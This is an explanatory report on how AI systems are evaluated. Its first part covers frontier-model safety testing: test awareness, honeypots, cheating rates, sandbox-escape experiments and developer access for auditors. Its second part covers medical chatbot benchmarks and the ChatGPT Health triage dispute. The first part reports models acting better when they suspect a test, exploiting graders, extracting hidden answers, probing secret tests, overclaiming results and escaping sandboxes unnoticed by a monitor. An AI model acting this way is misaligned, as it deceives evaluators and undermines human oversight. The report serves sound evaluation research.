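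Anthropic also has an investigator review each transcript from an automated audit using interpretability tools, which give readouts of a model's internal states. A judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is closer to what an evaluator needs than a count of how often a model suspects a test. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The choices in those 43% of transcripts could be trivial, or they could be decisions not to cheat.

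### Changing what the model is told

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) directly measured how telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat, and some runs began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs with that line and 34% without it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (53% with it and 57% without).

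The tasks were otherwise identical, so the line very probably changed Fable 5.2's behaviour. It is less clear how far the result extends. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. They chose the line because it had produced the most telling change in earlier experiments, and few real users would write anything like it.

In the same work, Fable 5.2 also hardly ever cheated on most of the honeypots in a larger collection. Its cheating rate averaged about 10%, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. peralice at first wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem, but Fable 5.2 then cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and that it improved greatly only on recognisable traps.

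If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a safety test could understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the evaluator's runs, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in about 1.4% of them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, users will encounter misbehaviour in about 9.6% of them, seven times as often. Running the test more times would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but no closer to 9.6%. The evaluator could look only at the runs where the model doesn't suspect a test, but there would be only about 20 of those in 500, and a model that misbehaves 10% of the time has about a one in eight chance of not misbehaving in any of 20 runs.

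Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests like the one that went wrong because they were better trained or because they were better at recognising tests. A good score is consistent with both explanations. Mythos 5's targets were real, so a model's belief that it is attacking simulated people does not excuse the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

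### What a failed test leaves open

Tests of ability have a different weakness. When a model fails one, the result shows only that this set-up did not bring out the ability. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and the results depend on the instructions, tools and computing budget.

A model can fail a test for mundane reasons, such as how the instructions are formatted or written. El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a model trained to expect conversations in a certain format may do much worse when it receives the same questions as raw text. Gaps in a task description, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, can also make a capable model fail.

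Tools can add abilities that the model alone lacks. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's first report on AI trends describes the software built around models as a key factor in what the most advanced systems can do. For instance, agents became more useful for designing biological material when they had a search tool or could run code. Memory can also add abilities, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

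With more computing power, a model can reason for longer or try more often. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of 20, a test with a single attempt will record a failure 95% of the time. With 64 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 96%. That counts as having the ability only if someone can pick out the right attempt. A hacker can, because the break-in works, but a doctor with 64 different diagnoses from a chatbot usually can't tell which is correct.

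Refusals can also hide an ability. In another AISI experiment described by 凤凰网, models had to break out of a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of the runs. When it tried to escape the most weakly protected sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. If the refusal rate was the same in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The 16% figure is a better guide to what this version would do when asked, while the 45% figure is a better guide to what might happen if someone found a way around the refusals. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

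Evaluators who want to find a model's limits therefore need more than the public product. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, a "railfree" version alongside the final one, access to the model's unedited reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software. A failure under these conditions would be stronger evidence of a limit than a failure on the public website, though the model might still succeed with a better set-up or a larger budget. A hospital buying a model has the opposite worry, that its staff may never use the model as skilfully as its testers did.

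### Long tasks and few repetitions

An agent works through many steps, and its early actions change the situation it faces later. For example, it may delete a file it will need. The websites it visits may also have changed since the previous run. Two runs of the same test can therefore differ a good deal, and a failure may come from a broken test environment. El Filali and Bedar argue that evaluators should treat this variation as a finding, because an agent that succeeds once and then fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is good.

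Long runs are expensive, so researchers often do only a few. If an agent succeeds five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, because an agent with that rate would succeed five times in a row one time in 20. Someone who relies on the agent every day needs to know how often it can complete many tasks in a row. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will complete ten in a row only 35% of the time.

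METR summarises an agent's ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5, by now an old model, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On a logistic curve drawn through those two points (against the logarithm of task length), the 95% horizon would be about two minutes. The 50% horizon is a fair way to compare models, but it is little help in deciding which tasks one could safely hand over.

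### Scores without the work

Agents can also reach a high score without doing the task, and this happened so often with GPT-5.6 Sol that METR could not settle on a time horizon. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid small programs in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests would check. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

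| Runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The first line is METR's usual method. It probably understates the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval runs past 11,000 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It also believes that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get different figures for the same model. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores OpenAI shared.

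Such a table can include only cheating that was detected. peralice nearly missed a case with Fable 5.2. The automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating, but the model's account made this look like a mistake by the grader. On closer inspection, the numbers in the model's code differed from those in its description by enough to change what the solution did. In August 2026, METR found that OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

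### What developers let evaluators see

Much of what an evaluator would need to check is inside the developer's own systems. METR argues that GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating is in one respect reassuring, because OpenAI noticed and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because training could have taught that model to avoid detection. The first argument seems weaker than the second, since catching barely concealed misconduct is poor evidence that a developer would catch well-concealed misconduct. METR says that a traditional test before release cannot settle the question, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

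Developers have begun to grant some of that access. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor a company's internal agents. The first was at Anthropic, and the second, with a colleague from Redwood Research, was at OpenAI. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that were new to the testers.

The deepest access so far was for METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised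 by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

That reason is serious, because if rapid progress is the danger, a report that taught competitors how to speed up would add to it. But the same redactions protect a commercial advantage, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given deletion serves. The remaining evidence is less precise than the conclusion of "about twice", so a reader who accepts that figure relies partly on METR's word. Bot Mutiny reports that the speed-up in Anthropic's index of benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under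 different methods of analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers.

There is some reason to trust METR's word. It could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. It has also criticised Anthropic in public after seeing private material. A review by METR (2026) found that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

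Still, METR needs the companies' permission to do this work. Midway through the study of Anthropic's research, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat such work as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the study and accepts the redactions as a condition of getting it, but wants the US Congress to subpoena the company and read the full version.

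## Medical exam questions and written patient cases

Testing a model's medical knowledge does not require the access that METR had to negotiate. Anyone with an account can give a chatbot exam questions or written patient cases and compare its answers with an answer key. Most of the published evidence on medical chatbots comes from tests like these. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 761 evaluations of language models in medicine, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

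### Why licensing examinations became the usual evidence

Researchers used to train each medical AI model for one job, such as picking out drug names in doctors' notes, and test it on that job. Language models can attempt almost any task without retraining, so people wanted a general measure of clinical ability, at least to decide which models to study more closely. According to Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, licensing examinations served as that measure because the questions were easy to get, researchers could mark answers without a doctor's help, and doctors have to pass the same examinations. Gong and colleagues add that clinicians and administrators immediately understand what a pass means. The American pass mark is about 60%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% on MedQA, the collection of licensing questions that Alaa and colleagues found to be a poor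 guide to performance on hospital notes.

Written exams can help license doctors because examiners assume that someone who has learned the facts can also apply them to a patient. Language models store enormous numbers of facts but apply them less reliably, so the same score is weaker evidence about a model than about a medical student. Wen and colleagues tested this weakness in construct validity directly.

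The researchers started with questions that the models had already answered correctly and changed them in ways that should not affect anyone who understood the medicine. When they shuffled the options, the larger models mostly kept choosing the right one, but the smaller models often did not, which suggests that they had memorised the original answer. The researchers then replaced the right option with "None of the above", and all eight models still often picked a wrong answer. When the instructions, but not the options, mentioned that there might be no right answer, most models recognised such questions less than 40% of the time. This failure could matter in a clinic, where a doctor may give a chatbot a list of possible diagnoses that leaves out the correct one.

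Wen and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, who also have exam habits. The models they tested are now old, but making the alterations takes no medical expertise, so a hospital could cheaply repeat the test on a current model.

### Knowledge tests and practice tests

Gong and colleagues screened 3,917 records and found 39 benchmarks for language models in clinical medicine. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge (mostly exam questions), 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. The practice tests come closer to a doctor's work. In MedAgentBench, for example, a model does 300 tasks in a simulated records system filled with data from Stanford Hospital. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests but 45% to 69% on the practice tests. Gong and colleagues conclude that exams are "misleading proxies for clinical competence."

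The review reports a gap of 39 to 45 percentage points between knowledge and practice, calculated by subtracting the bottom of the practice range from each end of the knowledge range. Subtracting the top of the practice range instead gives a gap of only 15 to 21 points. The gap is smaller still in the review's table of best results, which lists 78.6% for GPT-4 on MedQA and 69.2% for the best model on a Spanish licensing examination, while Claude 3.5 completed 69.7% of the tasks in MedAgentBench.

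These figures also come from different models and measure different things, such as correct answers, completed tasks or points on a marking scheme. A low percentage may only mean the test is hard. DiagnosisArena, the source of the lowest figure in the practice range, uses difficult cases from leading medical journals. The best model diagnosed 45.8% of them correctly, while practising doctors averaged 20%. Gong and colleagues express low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks, although their conclusion calls the evidence "definitive."

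A comparison is fairer when the format of the cases changes but the task stays the same. In one such study cited by the review, models diagnosed 82% of patients correctly from written vignettes and 62.7% in a conversation over several turns. This supports the direction of the review's conclusion, but the gap is about half as large.

### Marking a conversation with a rubric

Some benchmarks grade a model's replies with a rubric, a list of things that a good reply should or should not contain. The best known is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. OpenAI developed it with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the tested model writes the next reply. A grading model then checks which criteria the reply meets. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative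 for harmful or mistaken content, and the score is the reply's total divided by the highest possible total.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever, and the rubric gives 8 points for advising urgent care, 4 for asking the baby's age and 3 for plain language, and takes away 6 for suggesting aspirin. A reply that advises urgent care in plain language but also suggests aspirin earns 5 points out of 15, or 33%. A rubric can therefore penalise a dangerous error more heavily than a minor omission, which a count of right answers cannot do. Because the score is a share of points, the 60% that OpenAI's o3 scored in 2025 does not mean that four patients in ten received bad advice.

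The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 and o3 both outscored replies written by doctors. Doctors had been able to raise the scores of older models' replies by editing them, but they could not do so for these two models. The models may have scored higher partly because they were more thorough, since a doctor who writes three good sentences loses points for every criterion they don't mention.

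*HealthBench Professional*, a successor from spring 2026, covers work that doctors bring to ChatGPT, namely advice on a patient's care, documentation and medical research. At least three doctors wrote and revised the rubric for each example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at its launch:

| Source of the replies | Score |
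|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 11 points more than the model it runs on, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were only about one point apart. Choosing a product could therefore matter more than choosing between leading models. The Decoder asks how much of the 11 points comes from how OpenAI built the benchmark, whose examples are conversations with the product. But OpenAI also selected examples that were difficult for its own models, which would lower its scores relative to those of doctors and competitors. Nobody outside the company can say which effect is larger.

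A Chinese benchmark has a similar conflict of interest. For *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), 32 specialists helped to write 2,069 open questions and the rules for marking the answers. The benchmark's 30 criteria are weighted from 1 to 5, so missing a lethal drug interaction lowers a score more than a small factual slip. Six models averaged 57.2% overall and 54.7% on safety, and did worse in high-risk situations. MedGPT scored highest by a wide margin, and its maker, Medlinker, is the first affiliation listed on the paper. The usual grader was DeepSeek-R1, a version of which was also among the models tested. Gong and colleagues rely on this benchmark alone when they put models' accuracy on safety at 40% to 50%, which is lower than the published average of 54.7%.

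### The ChatGPT Health triage study

A dispute over one product shows how much a result can depend on the choice of cases and the form of the answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York began testing it two days later. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), examines its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. The best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed.

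The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, while the other added measurements such as blood test results. Three doctors independently assigned each of the 60 versions one of four levels of urgency. A meant that the patient could stay at home and watch the symptoms, B that an appointment in the coming weeks would do, C that a doctor should see the patient in the next day or two, and D that the patient needed an emergency department immediately. The doctors agreed closely (kappa 0.90). For half the versions, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

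The researchers then varied four details of every vignette: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether someone close to them had played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care. The 16 combinations produced 60 × 16 = 960 responses. In every prompt, the researchers instructed the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to answer with a short explanation, one letter and a confidence score. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

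For the 30 vignettes with a single correct level, the results were:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

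For another 24 vignettes, including suspected appendicitis and a blood clot in the leg, the doctors accepted either C or D. The chatbot's answers to these were acceptable 99.5% of the time. The headline figure therefore covers just the patients for whom the doctors accepted only immediate emergency care.

### Sixty-four answers to four cases

The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and the 64 responses concern four vignettes about two illnesses. One is a worsening asthma attack. The other is diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. The errors were very unevenly spread:

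| Vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asking four people the same question 16 times each produces 64 answers but only four people's opinions. Repeated answers to a written patient case also resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent answers. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per case and *ρ* is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between cases. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information.

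The 64 answers would count as 64 independent answers if *ρ* were 0 and as four if it were 1. The counts in the table give a *ρ* of about 0.62 and a design effect of about 10, so the 64 answers are equivalent to roughly six independent ones. This widens the 95% margin on the 52% from 12 percentage points either way to about 39. Even that margin is too narrow, because the four vignettes describe only two illnesses. The 52% is therefore close to uninformative as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in general.

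One of the journal's reviewers noticed the small number of emergencies before publication. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would reduce under-triage to 17%, but that figure also depends on which emergencies the researchers chose. The reviewer then objected that "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times," since most of the variations hardly changed its answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed, and wrote in the paper that nobody had yet tested whether the failure extends to other acute illnesses. After another reviewer's comment, they replaced a title about "consumer-facing artificial intelligence" with one that named only ChatGPT Health.

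Much of this caution was lost when the result reached the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) said that the chatbot generally handled clear-cut emergencies correctly, but also that it had under-triaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care, without saying that there were four such cases. The physician Kenny Lin reported the 52% figure to family doctors in the same way in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

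The repetition does provide good evidence that ChatGPT Health's error with the asthma patient was not due to chance. Its advice was not urgent enough in 28 of 32 responses, whatever the patient's race or sex. In its explanations, it often cited the patient's ability to still speak in full sentences as reassuring. The senior author, Girish Nadkarni, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the difficulty lay in cases with an "element of time," where a patient who is stable now may soon get worse.

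### The replication

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) suspected that the form of the prompt had caused some of the errors. People who consult a chatbot don't usually demand a single-letter answer or forbid it to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, the researchers report two experiments on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

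For the first, they used language models to write 17 new cases under a doctor's direction. Five models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time with the exam-style prompt, and 70.1% of the time when they received a message like a patient's and could answer freely. The researchers also took one asthma case and changed only the form of the answer. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care in 25 attempts:

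| Model | Forced to choose a letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

Three models scored between 0% and 24% when they answered with a letter, and 100% when they answered in their own words. A hospital that saw only the letter scores would probably reject all three for failing to recognise a dangerous asthma attack, even though they could give the right advice.

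This was a new asthma patient, however, and not the one in the Mount Sinai study. For the second experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues took the 60 original vignettes, each in its plainest version, and gave them to six models. They compared the original wording with a version in a patient's own words, and a forced letter with free text. A second doctor checked the rewritten vignettes without seeing any model's answers, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the urgency or content of a case. This time free text did slightly worse than the original prompt:

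| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The gap between 81.8% and 78.7% is small. It was statistically significant in the main test (p = 0.020), but that test did not account for the vignettes coming in related pairs. The differences in the last column are much larger, though they are based on the same four vignettes as the original 52%. All eight under-triaged answers to the original prompt concerned the asthma patient without measurements.

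### From prose to a letter

A computer can score an answer given as a letter directly, but when the answer is a paragraph of advice, a grader has to decide which letter it matches. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two models as graders, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged their results. The graders had to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. They disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to the rewritten vignettes.

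The four-point scale has no level between C, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D, going to the emergency department now, yet much of the models' advice fell between the two. For the ketoacidosis patient without measurements, the typical answer was that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The graders mostly scored this as C. Among the free-text answers to the rewritten emergency vignettes, every one counted as under-triage had received a C. When the same models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D for this patient every time.

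The experiment can't establish that the advice was equally good in both formats and only the scoring differed, because the models wrote a new answer in each format. Being forced to choose may have made them more cautious. A related study by Fraile Navarro and another group examined the internal activity of small open models as they handled the same vignettes. Features related to medicine were active while the models read a case in either format, but inactive when they picked a letter. This suggests that, at least in small models, the format affects how a model produces its answer rather than how it understands the case.

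The checking doctor also read 24 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, and looked again at 15 where their label had differed from both graders' labels or from the original standard. In all 15, the doctor agreed with at least one grader about what the model had recommended, but the doctor's choice of appropriate care level matched the Mount Sinai standard in only six. In these cases, the doctors disagreed about the right answer more often than the graders misread the models.

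The asthma vignettes show why. In the version with measurements, Ramaswamy and colleagues cite raised carbon dioxide in the blood and weak breathing as signs that the patient's lungs may soon fail. The other version leaves out those measurements but keeps D as the only correct answer. The checking doctor did not think this patient, who can speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses, had to go to the emergency department immediately. One doctor's opinion does not overturn the agreement of three, but it makes this vignette a poor basis for counting errors.

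### Why the two experiments disagree

The two experiments used different patients. In the first, the models recommended emergency care for the asthma patient in 90% of their answers to patient-style messages, and in all 125 free-text answers when the researchers changed only the form of the answer. In the second, none of the 12 free-text answers about the original asthma patient without measurements counted as emergency advice. The new ketoacidosis patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly, while the original one was at a much earlier stage and could still keep water down.

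The first experiment also changed several things at once. Its exam-style prompts included background instructions that the patient-style messages lacked, so the 6.4-point improvement cannot be attributed to free text alone. The second experiment kept the facts of each case fixed and varied the wording and the answer format separately. With the original wording, free text made little difference to overall accuracy, but it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the case was in a patient's words. In those cases, the graders had to reduce more varied advice to one of four letters.

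Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed their conclusion accordingly. The first version of their paper reported only the first experiment, and its title attributed triage failure to format and "not model capability." The revised title says "not only model capability," and they no longer claim that natural conversation generally restores a model's performance. Forcing a choice produced failures in one set of cases and removed them in the other, so neither format is a neutral measure of a model's knowledge.

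Further instructions can also change the result. When the researchers told the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious an illness is from how soon it needs treatment, GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose to 90.0%, the highest in the paper, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell to 66.7%. Each model had only one run, but the spread suggests that a buyer should test a product with the instructions it will use.

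### What survives of each claim

The replication largely undermines the 52% as a general rate. Its plainest criticism, which Ramaswamy and colleagues had conceded before publication, concerns the sample. It also shows that under-triage by the same six models on the same four vignettes can range from 17% to 50%, depending on the form of the question and answer. Quoting a single percentage for "AI triage" therefore leaves out test conditions that strongly affect the result.

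But Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models through an API, not ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, ChatGPT Health was running a version of GPT-5 mini, which was not among those models. ChatGPT Health's errors may have come from a weaker model, OpenAI's instructions or the prompt, and the replication can't separate these possible causes.

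The asthma case that includes measurements gives some reason to blame the product. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in 13 of 16 responses, while the six models in the replication, given the same style of prompt, chose the emergency department in all 12 of theirs. Requiring a letter as the answer therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The two sets of responses aren't exactly comparable, because the replication used only the plainest version of each vignette.

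That choice also makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that it under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes (25%) in their plainest versions. But for the asthma patient without measurements, the plainest version happened to be the only one of 16 that received emergency advice. The 25% is accurate for those four responses, but it leaves out the failures in the other 15 versions of the asthma case.

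During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that making the chatbot answer with a letter makes answers easy to compare and avoids subjective interpretation afterwards. The difficulty of grading prose in the replication gives that argument some support. They also argued that 52% was probably a lower bound, since the chatbot was unlikely to do better with the incomplete information that real patients provide. This second argument is weak because real patients can answer questions, and because the chatbot in the study under-triaged ketoacidosis in five of 16 responses with measurements and in none without them.

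The dispute about emergencies has less bearing on their results for the other vignettes. When someone close to the patient played down the symptoms, the chatbot's advice on borderline cases changed in 13.3% of responses, compared with 3.3% otherwise. About half of the changes in these cases were towards less urgent care. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but they had too little data to rule out a harmful one.

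They also tested whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis helpline when a patient mentioned suicidal thoughts. The banner is a product feature, so no grader had to interpret an answer to tell whether it appeared. It appeared erratically, in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the case had no laboratory results and in none once normal results were added. This is strong evidence that the safeguard was unreliable for these patients.

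Nadkarni went further in Mount Sinai's announcement and called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk." The counts give that claim much less support. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had identified a method of suicide, and in 23 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. Nearly all of the difference comes from one scenario in each group. The researchers themselves told the reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and clinical severity.

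OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." OpenAI told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while the company worked on safety. It also told Pulse, a publication for British doctors, that it continually updates the model.

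The point about conversation has some support. Pu and colleagues found that a later version usually asked the user for more information. In the replication, 60% of the free-text answers to the rewritten vignettes made the next step depend on information the model had not been given, such as a glucose reading. But a chatbot that asks good questions may still give bad advice after receiving the answers, and OpenAI's statements included no evidence about this. Because the product is updated frequently, the January result may no longer describe it, which is also a reason to test it again.

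Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test that would address much of the disagreement. Researchers would write the patient's answers in advance, let the chatbot ask its questions, and score its advice only at the end. Every product would be tested on the same patient and could continue past one message. Settling the argument about ChatGPT Health would require running this test on the product itself, with many more than two kinds of emergency and a scale that includes a level for same-day care.

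## Experiments with people who use the AI

Even a test with scripted answers, like the one Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose, leaves out the person who decides what to tell a chatbot and what to do with its reply. A chatbot that correctly treats a sudden, severe headache as an emergency still won't help a user who leaves out the word "sudden" or ignores its advice. Doctors can also make poor use of good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes an experiment with 227 radiologists in which an AI model read chest X-rays better than 78% of them, as measured by AUC. Yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average with its help, because they gave its results too little weight. An evaluator who wants to know how good people's decisions will be therefore has to test the person and the model together.

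The usual method is a randomised user experiment. Researchers write cases with agreed answers, recruit people like those who would use the AI, and randomly assign them to work with or without it. They then score the participants' decisions. Random assignment makes the groups similar, on average, in education, medical knowledge and anything else that might affect their decisions. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely cause.

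*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for clinical practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians working alone, and that contests between AI and physicians reveal little about this. A separate comparison, between people using the AI and the AI alone, shows how much of the model's ability its users fail to benefit from.

### Chatbots and the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through an online panel for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to pick out what mattered. Four other doctors, who had not seen the first group's answers, listed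 the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant received up to two scenarios at random and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five steps (self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance) and named the conditions behind their choice.

Chance assigned the participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, a model from the company Cohere that searches the internet before answering. People in the control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the NHS, Britain's public health service. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

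| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right care 56.3% of the time. Every group of people using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time.

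Neither result was better than the control group's. The four groups did not differ statistically in their choice of care. Overall, 43.0% of answers were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious their condition was. With 600 answers per group, the 95% margin of error on a difference between groups is about ±5.6 percentage points, so the study could have missed a small benefit or harm.

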